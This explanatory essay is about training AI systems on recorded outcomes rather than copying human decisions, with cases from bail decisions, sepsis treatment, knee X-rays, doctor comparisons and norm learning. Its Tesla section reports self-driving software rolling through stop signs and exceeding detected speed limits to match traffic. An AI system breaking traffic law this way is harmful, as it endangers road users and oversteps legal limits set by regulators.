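Courts and hospitals record outcomes, such as whether a defendant came back for trial or a patient left intensive care alive. An AI system can learn from these outcomes instead of copying judges' and doctors' decisions, much as a Go program learns from its wins. But every game of Go has a result, whereas a court never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The rules of Go also define success, while getting defendants to return for trial is only part of the purpose of bail.

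### Two models from one set of bail records

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied these decisions using records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date.

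In the working-paper version of their study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe in detail two models trained on the records. One uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether a judge will release them. This is behaviour cloning, with the judges as demonstrators. The other uses the same information to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date if released. Because it is trained on what defendants did, it can reveal that a kind of defendant whom judges usually release is in fact a high risk.

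The researchers used a natural experiment to compare the models with the judges. Which judge hears a case depends mainly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of their defendants. The researchers let each model choose which of these released defendants to jail, until the overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They knew how all the defendants the model could choose from had behaved, because the lenient judges had released them.

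The table shows the comparison with the second most lenient fifth, who jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth did.

| Who chose the additional people to jail | Fall in missed court dates after jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model of defendants' behaviour | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

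The model of judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Goldberg's models of clinicians had. It was trained on the pooled decisions of many judges, but models trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so pooling doesn't explain the whole gain. Judges also have information that is missing from the model's data, such as how a defendant dresses and behaves in court, but on average, whatever made them depart from their usual practice made their decisions worse.

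The model of defendants' behaviour did better still, because it could also correct mistakes that the judges shared. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that copying the judges achieves roughly half of the gain from predicting defendants. In the table, the share is half when measured by jailing and about a third by missed court dates. The judges' largest errors concerned the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of the people the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

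### The people whose outcomes nobody saw

The exercise above only involves jailing more people. A system that replaced judges completely would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and there is no record of what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On this assumption, releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first, would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% with no more jailing, or reduce jailing by 41.9% with no more missed court dates.

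The assumption fails if judges make good use of information that nobody recorded. The paper gives the example of judges who notice gang tattoos. Suppose that 20 of 100 young defendants have such a tattoo, and that 16 of these 20 would miss court if released, as would eight of the other 80. The judges jail the 20 and release the rest, of whom 10% miss court. A researcher who sees only the defendants' ages would apply the same rate to the jailed 20 and expect two of them to miss court, instead of 16. The researcher would therefore predict 10 missed court dates if all 100 were released, when there would be 24.

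Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The estimated gains shrank, but missed court dates would still fall by about 14%, or jailing by about 19%. The gains remain mainly because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are known.

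Inconsistency harms judges' individual decisions, but it makes the selective labels problem easier to solve. If every judge jailed everyone with a certain kind of record, a model could not learn that some of these people were safe to release, because none of them would have been released. When judges disagree or waver, they release some of these people, and a model can learn from what happens next. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes this argument about screening job applicants. In his model, an algorithm can remove the biases in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will preserve the biases or make them worse.

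### What else a judge may want

A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may have misjudged the risk, or may have had another aim. Judges might, for example, care more about preventing violent crime than missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants. A model that predicts only missed court dates could do better than judges on that measure by doing worse on their other aims.

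Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. With no change in the jailing rate, releasing people by their predicted risk of missing court would also reduce re-arrests by 11%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%. Using a model trained to predict those three crimes would reduce them by 57%. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and would have made up 90.1% of those the model jailed. When they required the model to match the judges on this percentage, it kept almost all of its advantage over them.

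Matching the judges may be too low a standard of fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that the disparate impact of judges' decisions accounted for two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City. Disparate impact here means treating people of different races differently when their risk of misconduct is the same, whatever the cause. A model that predicts judges' decisions would tend to learn this pattern too, because it is systematic.

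The researchers chose bail because the law limits what a judge may consider. They warn that the same method would be misleading for sentencing, where a judge may also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even for bail, they had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which a judge might consider whether or not the law allows it. Whether an algorithm counts as an improvement can also depend on the aim chosen. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a tentative simulation suggesting that consistently following a sentencing algorithm in Virginia would have shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. The legislature mainly wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people, so this would be a success by its standard, but a failure for anyone who cared only about reoffending.

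### Mistakes that no preference can excuse

Researchers can show that a judge is mistaken without knowing exactly what the judge wants, but they have to make some assumptions, which Rambachan (2022) sets out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. If a judge's preferences may depend on every recorded detail of a case, any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions presents the same difficulty. Rambachan therefore assumes that only a few characteristics, such as the defendant's race and age, affect how much the judge minds jailing someone or having them miss court. The others, such as previous missed court dates, matter only because they help the judge predict whether the defendant will miss court.

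Suppose a judge sees many defendants of the same race and age group. She releases some whose records suggest a high risk, and 40% of them miss court. She jails others whose records suggest a low risk. More lenient judges have released many people like these, and their outcomes imply that at most 25% of the people she jailed would have missed court. She could have jailed the same number of people and had fewer missed court dates by jailing some of the high-risk defendants instead of some of the low-risk ones. That would have been better however lenient or strict she wants to be with defendants of this race and age.

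*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, at least 5,000 each. It found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, reacting too little to differences in risk and so treating the highest-risk and lowest-risk people too similarly. The figure is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. It also depends on the assumption about judges' preferences. If judges are more lenient with parents, for example, and parents are more likely to miss court, a failed test might reflect this leniency instead of a mistake.

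Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. The estimates use a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing as the score, and assume the worst about missing outcomes. Replacing these judges only for defendants at the extremes of risk never worsened the score and sometimes improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants could worsen it by up to 25%, depending on the weights. Kleinberg and colleagues' results looked more uniformly favourable partly because their comparison pools the judges. According to Rambachan, pooling requires assuming that all the judges have the same preferences and equally good private information.

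### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many American courts now give judges a risk score and a recommendation that the judges can ignore. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who worked with such a system. For each judge, it estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Comparing at equal release rates prevents a judge from looking unskilled merely for being lenient.

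About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 69% did worse than releasing people at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the city had released everyone, 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% did, so the judges as a group released people slightly riskier than the average defendant.

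The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out how, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the information that the algorithm also had. The skilled judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the less skilled ones did worse than theirs. The skilled judges therefore appear to have used valid information that the model missed, which the lens model equation represents as a positive C. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, whereas the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, so a court could not let only the best tenth overrule the algorithm.

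These studies estimate what an algorithm would have achieved. Randomised trials can directly measure how judges decide with and without its advice, and the results so far are less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate.

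This does not directly contradict the New York results, because the trial concerned a different court and a much simpler score than Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and the judge may have been unusually good. But the simplicity of the score may not fully explain the difference, since the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study was also a simple points system and it outperformed most judges. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless one considers a new crime much worse than jailing someone needlessly. Judging the recommendations therefore requires a value judgment that is not in the records.

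A recommendation can also change the decisions that later systems will learn from. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime. Avoiding blame would then be another aim that a record of missed court dates leaves out.

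### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

Unlike a bail judge, who makes one decision for each defendant, a doctor in intensive care makes many for each patient, and each changes the situation for the next. In sepsis, an infection causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned entirely from old records, recommends doses of both. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, say it shows how reinforcement learning can make useful recommendations from intensive care data.

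1. The developers took records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar cases. Each group is a state, a rough description of how ill a patient is.
3. The developers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, counting zero as one of them. This gave 25 possible actions.
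4. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and turned the counts into probabilities.
5. They gave a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.
6. A planning program then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

Step 6 uses the equation

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

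where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and choosing the best treatments afterwards. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability from step 4 and R is the reward from step 5. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a death many hours later counted almost as much as an early one.

A system trained this way can do better than the doctors whose records it uses. Suppose that in some state 70% of doctors give a low dose, after which 80% of patients survive, and 30% give a high dose, after which 90% survive. Ignoring the discount, the low dose is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and the high dose is worth 80. Behaviour cloning would usually choose the low dose, but the planning program chooses the high one. It can also combine one doctor's good decision early in the illness with another doctor's good decision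 later. As a precaution, the developers limited it to treatments that doctors had given reasonably often in the same state.

The developers then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid on average than the doctors had given, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended.

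### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Those numbers are estimates, because no patient in the records had received treatment from the AI Clinician. Estimating the value of one policy from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation. The usual technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. If π is the new policy and π_d is the doctors' policy, a patient's weight is

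w = Π π(a | s) / π_d(a | s),

the product of these ratios over all the treatment steps. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time and the new policy always gives it, a patient who received it at a single decision counts twice, which makes up for the patients who did not. A patient who received a different dose doesn't count at all. The AI Clinician's developers softened this by assuming that their policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time, so that other patients still counted a little.

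The weights become a problem when there are many decisions. A stay of 72 hours has 18 four-hour steps. If doctors followed the recommendation half the time at each step, independently of the other steps, a patient's chance of receiving the recommended treatment throughout would be about 1 in 262,000. The expected number of such cases among 79,073 patients is 0.3. Even if doctors followed it 80% of the time, only about 1,400 patients would match at every step. A large database can therefore provide very little evidence about a policy that doctors rarely followed. Omer Gottesman and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that importance sampling in effect selects the few patient histories that agree with the new policy. Their later *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* warns that the effective sample size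 therefore depends on the policy being tested.

The patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unrepresentative. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy of never treating critically ill patients could get a very high score. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so hardly any of the recorded deaths would count towards the policy's score. For example, suppose a hospital has 900 mildly ill patients, 95% of whom survive with or without a drug, and 100 critically ill patients, all of whom receive the drug and 40% of whom survive. Doctors leave half of the mildly ill patients untreated. Only these untreated patients match a policy of never giving the drug, so the weighted estimate of the policy's survival rate is 95%, compared with the doctors' actual rate of 89.5%. The policy looks better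 than the doctors, though it would withhold the drug from every critically ill patient.

The AI Clinician could choose only among treatments that doctors commonly gave in each state, so it could not have recommended anything so extreme if its states had separated critically ill patients from the rest. But 750 states cannot capture everything a doctor notices, and doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose one state contains 100 severely ill and 100 moderately ill patients who look the same in the recorded variables. Doctors can still tell them apart, and they give the higher dose mainly to the severely ill.

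| | Survived on the higher dose | Survived on the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Moderately ill | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Everyone in the state | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The higher dose is better for both kinds of patient, but the lower dose looks far better overall because the patients who received it were less ill. A program given only the bottom row will recommend the lower dose to everyone. Importance sampling will then confirm that this is an improvement, since it relies on the same states. Adding data from more patients, or from a second hospital where doctors make the same distinction between patients, would not help. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* gives a similar example, in which patients who received fluids earlier have worse outcomes because their clinical situations differed. It stresses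 that adjusting for this becomes much harder when doctors make a series of decisions.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations has the same weakness. Doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are not responding to the usual ones. So even if a rule recommended the same typical dose to everyone, deaths could still rise as doctors departed from it.

In a 2019 critique, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients instead of averages over thousands, and questioned whether it had learned an optimal strategy. Individual cases matter because a system can score well on average and still make recommendations that a doctor would reject at once. The method gives some reason for concern because each recommendation depends only on the patient's current state, and nothing in the reward discourages abrupt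 changes of dose. A small change in a patient's measurements can therefore lead to a very different recommendation four hours later.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the doctors. Hospital databases date a laboratory result from when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician sometimes used results that the doctors had not yet received. The developers acknowledged this and called for clinical trials. These problems make the score of 84.5 against 56.9 weak evidence that the policy was good, though they don't show that it was bad.

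### Vasopressin, and evidence from trials

Later research has addressed narrower questions. In a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a system to determine only when to start vasopressin, a second drug that doctors can add when a patient with septic shock is already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. The system learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers then tested its rule on the records of more than 10,000 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

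The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted in line with the rule. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this corresponds to a death rate of about 35%.

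This evidence is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. The rule covers one yes-or-no decision instead of 25 possible treatments, so the care of many more patients matches it, and the result was similar across several sets of hospitals. But it is still an estimate from records. A doctor who starts vasopressin early may also be quicker to give antibiotics, and the adjustment can only account for differences that someone recorded. If the rule is right, doctors have been withholding a helpful drug from more than half of these patients. A randomised trial would be the way to test this.

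Learned policies have done well in some randomised trials of less dangerous decisions. In 2024, Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues reported a trial of 60 people with diabetes. A program sent half of them text messages encouraging them to take their medicine, and learned which kinds of message worked for each person. Their adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the people who received no messages (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Because the trial was randomised, differences in how ill the patients were are unlikely to explain this result. But the trial compared the learned messages with no messages, so it does not show that the program chose better than a nurse would have, or that its choices worked better than sending messages at random.

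A system that advises doctors must also influence them in the right way. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied how critical care physicians respond to AI advice about sepsis. It arranged the possible treatments in a grid and counted the one that experts had rated highest as optimal. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes because every treatment has a rating, even if no patient received it. But it measures agreement with expert opinion, so a treatment that saved more lives than experts expected would count as a mistake.

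### Learning from patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

If doctors' labels leave something out, a system can learn from a different target. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using signs such as narrowed joint spaces and bony growths. These grades match patients' pain poorly. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain on average than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades may miss something in the knee.

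Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021 with knee X-rays from more than 4,000 people who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in the knee, rather than the radiologists' grades. The racial gap in pain shrank by 9% when they compared patients with the same radiologist's grade, and by 43% when they compared patients with the same network score.

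The network could not have learned this by copying radiologists' grades, however many it received, because it found signs of pain that the standard grades leave out. A test that scored the network against those grades would have counted many of these findings as errors. The network reduced the unexplained gap less when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group of patients.

Reported pain is still a proxy. It varies with sleep, mood and what a person is used to, and most people want treatment to do more than lower their score on a questionnaire. Using X-rays limits this problem somewhat, because the network can learn only about the part of the pain related to something visible in the image. The study did not test whether patients with high network scores benefit from surgery. To use the scores to decide who should have a knee replacement, doctors would need records of outcomes after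 surgery, which would again be missing for everyone who had not been offered it.

### Comparisons with doctors in 2026

By 2026, large language models were outperforming doctors on many tests of medical reasoning. Elizabeth Nolan Brown describes several results in Reason, a US magazine. The main study, published in *Science* in April, tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which was already an old model by then.

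| Test | What it measured | o1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case studies | Whether a list of possible diagnoses included the right one | 78% | About 30% |
| Five written cases based on real patients | Two physicians' scores for the proposed next steps | 89% | 34% |
| Emergency room cases, at first assessment | Whether the diagnosis was exactly or very nearly right | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

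The gaps in the first two tests are very large. The gap was smaller in the third test, which is closer to ordinary practice because it used real emergency cases at a stage when little was known about the patient. It compared the model with only two doctors, so it is weak evidence of how the model would compare with the best ones. Two other physicians judged the answers without knowing which came from the model. None of the three tests measured whether patients recovered.

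A Swedish study found that AI-assisted mammography could be better at detecting breast cancer, which is evidence about radiologists working with AI, not about AI replacing them. The Mayo Clinic's model found signs of pancreatic cancer in CT scans an average of 475 days before doctors diagnosed it. Because the model was scored against the later diagnosis, it could be credited with finding signs that doctors had missed. But the 475-day figure comes only from patients who turned out to have cancer, and a useful screening test must also avoid false alarms among the far larger number of people who don't have it.

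In a *JAMA* paper, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla drew a much broader conclusion from such evidence. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, reports that they surveyed hundreds of studies and concluded that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, making diagnoses and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI working alone to provide better care in the "cognitive" parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. This prediction resembles Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges made an algorithm's decisions worse by overruling it, though a tenth of the judges improved them.

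John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the paper's conclusions. He cited a February article which found that most patients had difficulty getting the expertise they needed from AI chatbots. He accepts that AI tools have potential but wants a physician to remain in charge of patient care. His association represents doctors, who have an interest in that arrangement, and technology investors may have an interest in the opposite one.

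Whyte's objection about patients could hold even if the test scores are accurate. In a written case, a doctor has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. A patient at home may not know that a recent trip or a change in the colour of their urine is worth mentioning. A model that uses the facts in a written case better than doctors do can still give worse advice if it fails to obtain such facts from a patient, and a test that supplies them in advance cannot detect this.

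## Norms that people hold but do not follow

Records of outcomes can reveal a mistake that every judge or doctor makes, but no such records exist for most moral rules. Nobody in a slaveholding society could have measured the wrongness of slavery the way a court can count missed hearings. To behave morally better than people, a system has to get its moral standard from people, and what they do is often a poor guide to what they think is right.

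A regularity is something people usually do, whereas a norm is a standard by which they judge conduct right or wrong. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference by comparing a habit of going to the cinema on Saturdays with the rule that men take off their hats in church. Both may be equally common, but only breaking the hat rule draws criticism that people consider justified. A norm can therefore survive even if people often break it. If everyone sometimes lies to get out of a dinner invitation but resents it when friends do the same, they hold a norm against lying that they do not follow.

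A model trained by behaviour cloning on actions alone learns only how often people do something, so it cannot distinguish a habit from a rule, and it will copy breaches of the rule. People can fall short of the norms they hold in at least three ways, and each shows up differently in what they write.

| Shortfall | Example | What people write about it |
|---|---|---|
| People accept a rule but break it | Drivers roll through stop signs | The rule itself, along with complaints and excuses |
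| People apply a principle inconsistently | A judge who believes in equal treatment is harsher on Black defendants who pose the same risk | The principle, and many decisions that conflict with it |
| Almost nobody recognises a wrong | A society keeps slaves and has no abolitionists | Perhaps a general rule against cruelty, which nobody applies to this case |

### Rolling through stop signs

American drivers have to come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but many only slow down. Tesla's cars have also rolled through stop signs, for two different reasons.

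In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which let cars pass through some junctions without stopping completely. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop, including that the driver had enabled the function, the car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour, and it had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. In January 2022 Tesla agreed to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. Engineers had designed this behaviour, so the recall is not evidence about what a system learns from drivers.

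The second came with version 12 of FSD, which replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on videos of people driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated it in a live broadcast in August 2023. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that no line of code instructed the car to stop at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stop.

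If that figure is right, a system that imitated drivers perfectly would come to a full stop once in 200 approaches, and one that always took the most common action would never do so. Combining data from more drivers would not help, because nearly all of them make the same mistake.

Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Kothari does not explain how, but Tesla could have done this by selecting which recordings to train on. Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023), which summarises a biography of Musk, reports that Tesla's labellers looked for clips of people driving as a "five-star Uber driver" would. This standard may not be enough for stop signs, because passengers probably don't give a driver a lower rating for rolling through an empty junction. Labellers could also look specifically for full stops, and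 a million recorded approaches would contain about 5,000 of them. But people may stop mainly when somebody is crossing, so the chosen clips might contain few stops at empty junctions. The labellers would also have to know the rule already, because the system would learn how to stop from the drivers but would learn that it should stop only from the labellers' choice of clips.

Tesla has also paid people to drive well. *Article 39*, Tesla's undated submission to European regulators, says that FSD's network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and that trained operators have driven almost two million miles in Europe to record "golden" demonstrations. In tests in six European cities in 2025, FSD passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% of tests at intersections. The system failed a test if the safety driver had to take over. Tesla doesn't say why drivers took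 over, so we don't know how many of the 191 stop-sign failures were rolling stops. A rolling stop that the safety driver tolerated would have counted as a pass.

In the same submission, Tesla uses a regularity in place of a norm. It asks for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic, and presents this as a way to correct misread limits. As evidence, Tesla analysed 680 moments when the car was driving above the detected limit, and found that in 98% of them it was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. If the car had misread the limit, other drivers' speeds would be a sensible guide to the real one. But the result would be the same if everyone was speeding, because Tesla compared the car's speed with other drivers' speeds instead of the legal limit. In October 2026 the regulator began considering a petition which alleges that Tesla's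 robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the regulator has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

It is unclear whether drivers who roll through stop signs are breaking a norm they hold. By Hart's test, a norm exists where people criticise those who depart from it, and few people criticise a driver for rolling slowly through an empty junction with good visibility. Most drivers may hold a norm closer to the seven conditions of Tesla's recalled function than to the law. Teslarati reported that regulators were looking into whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that do not strictly follow traffic rules. A system that always stops would be better by the legal standard, but some drivers would just find it annoying.

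### How a system could learn a norm from people who break it

People leave records of much more than their conduct, so an AI system may be able to learn from those records to behave better than people do.

1. Human records contain laws, criticism, apologies and ideals as well as conduct.
2. A learner can model these separately from the conduct.
3. Further training can make the norm guide what the system does.
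4. So a system can learn from people to follow their norms better than they do.

Someone who is late for work every Monday might send a message to apologise each time. A system trained only on this person's arrival times would learn to be late. If it were also trained on the messages, it would have to predict the apologies, which is easier if it has learned that people think they should be on time. Each late arrival would add another apology to the training data.

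Some datasets already separate norms from conduct. *AI for identifying social norm violation*, a 2023 study, used Moral Stories, a dataset in which each story gives a norm, a situation, a person's intention, one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, the norm is that you should not help companies generate pollution, and Sally, a biologist, wants a prestigious job. She can follow the norm by working on sustainable agriculture or break it by working for a company that makes chemical fertilisers. The labels let a model learn the norm separately from what Sally does, but they contain the writer's judgement. Someone who thought mainly of the people fertilisers help feed might not consider the fertiliser job wrong.

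*The Specification Trap* implies that the four steps above could at most show that a system can learn which norms people hold and act on them. Whether those norms are good is a separate question, which becomes pressing when a whole society is wrong.

### A system trained on the texts of a slaveholding society

The first premise is clearly true for lying and lateness, since people complain about both. It might fail for a language model trained only on what people in the American South wrote and read before the Civil War.

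Suppose first that the texts include writing by dissenters, such as abolitionist pamphlets and the autobiographies of people who had escaped from slavery. The model can learn the case against slavery from people who made it. But if 1% of the texts that discuss slavery condemn it, a perfect imitator will condemn it 1% of the time, and low-temperature sampling will reduce this almost to zero. To do better, something must make the model favour the dissenters' view over the majority's. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls a similar problem skill selection, but here no later test shows who was right.

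The texts do contain some clues. In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech about the Fourth of July in which he accused Americans of celebrating principles of liberty that they denied to enslaved people. His argument relied on norms that his audience already held. He also pointed out that Southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and that nobody passes such laws about animals, so Southern lawmakers had in effect acknowledged that enslaved people could reason.

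A model trained without any text that condemns slavery would still have much of Douglass's evidence, including the Declaration of Independence, the laws against teaching enslaved people to read, and newspaper advertisements for runaways that mentioned their scars or guessed that they had gone to find a husband or wife. These texts record facts whose significance their writers ignored. In principle, the model could combine those facts with a general rule against cruelty and conclude that slavery was wrong.

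The first of two obstacles is that an inconsistency can be resolved by giving up either side. Douglass wanted Americans to keep the principle of equality and abandon slavery. Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said in an 1861 speech that the founders had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. Both men removed the contradiction, so a model that had learned only to be consistent could have followed either.

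The second obstacle is the training. Training a model to predict these texts would not reward it for stating a conclusion that none of them contains. If it did state the conclusion, its developers would probably treat this as a fault, and raters from the same society would mark the answer down. Training on their judgements would then make the model condemn slavery less often.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect the dominant patterns of people's recorded past, and warns that relying on them will project those patterns into the future. The historical record is also unrepresentative. Slaveholders could write letters, laws and newspapers, while most enslaved people had no chance to learn to write. A model that reflected the whole record would also reflect criticism such as Douglass's. That helps with wrongs that somebody had already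 described, but much less with wrongs that nobody has yet put into words. Vallor's broader point is that people have to work out for themselves what they should become, and a reflection of their past cannot do that for them.

### Many rules fit the same record

The second premise is that a learner can separate the norm from the conduct. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a well-known argument that this is harder than it seems. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. But all of their earlier answers also fit another rule, which Kripke calls "quus". It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Under that rule the right answer is 5, and the person's earlier answers do not rule out that they were following it.

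Including the answers a person would give in future does not solve the problem, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry a digit would get many sums wrong, but we can call those answers wrong only if we already know that the person means to add. Kripke concludes that no fact about the person determines which rule they are following, a much stronger claim than that the record of their answers is too short. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem creates a similar difficulty for inferring aims from behaviour.

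"Quus" is an odd rule, and a learner that prefers simple rules would reject it. People also state many norms in words, which helps. But some alternatives are quite natural. People can criticise only the lies they find out about, so a record of their criticism fits two rules equally well:

- Do not lie.
- Do not let anyone find out that you have lied.

The second rule is hardly more complicated than the first. Telling them apart takes a different kind of record, such as a diary in which somebody feels guilty about a lie that nobody discovered, or a novel that depicts such a lie. A model trained on varied texts is more likely to learn the right rule than one trained only on complaints, although it will still meet cases that none of its texts cover.

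Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, makes it even harder to account for wrongs that nobody recognises. On this account, we say someone is adding correctly when their answers agree with those the rest of us are inclined to give. This works well for arithmetic, but if the same were true of morality, it would be hard to explain how a whole society could be mistaken about slavery.

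### Judging facts and judging violations

A system may apply a rule differently from the people who made it, even when everyone knows the rule's wording. A natural way to automate a rule is to train a system to recognise the relevant facts and then apply the rule by logic. For example, if an apartment building bans large dogs, the system only has to recognise large dogs. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this approach reproduces people's own judgements of whether a rule has been broken.

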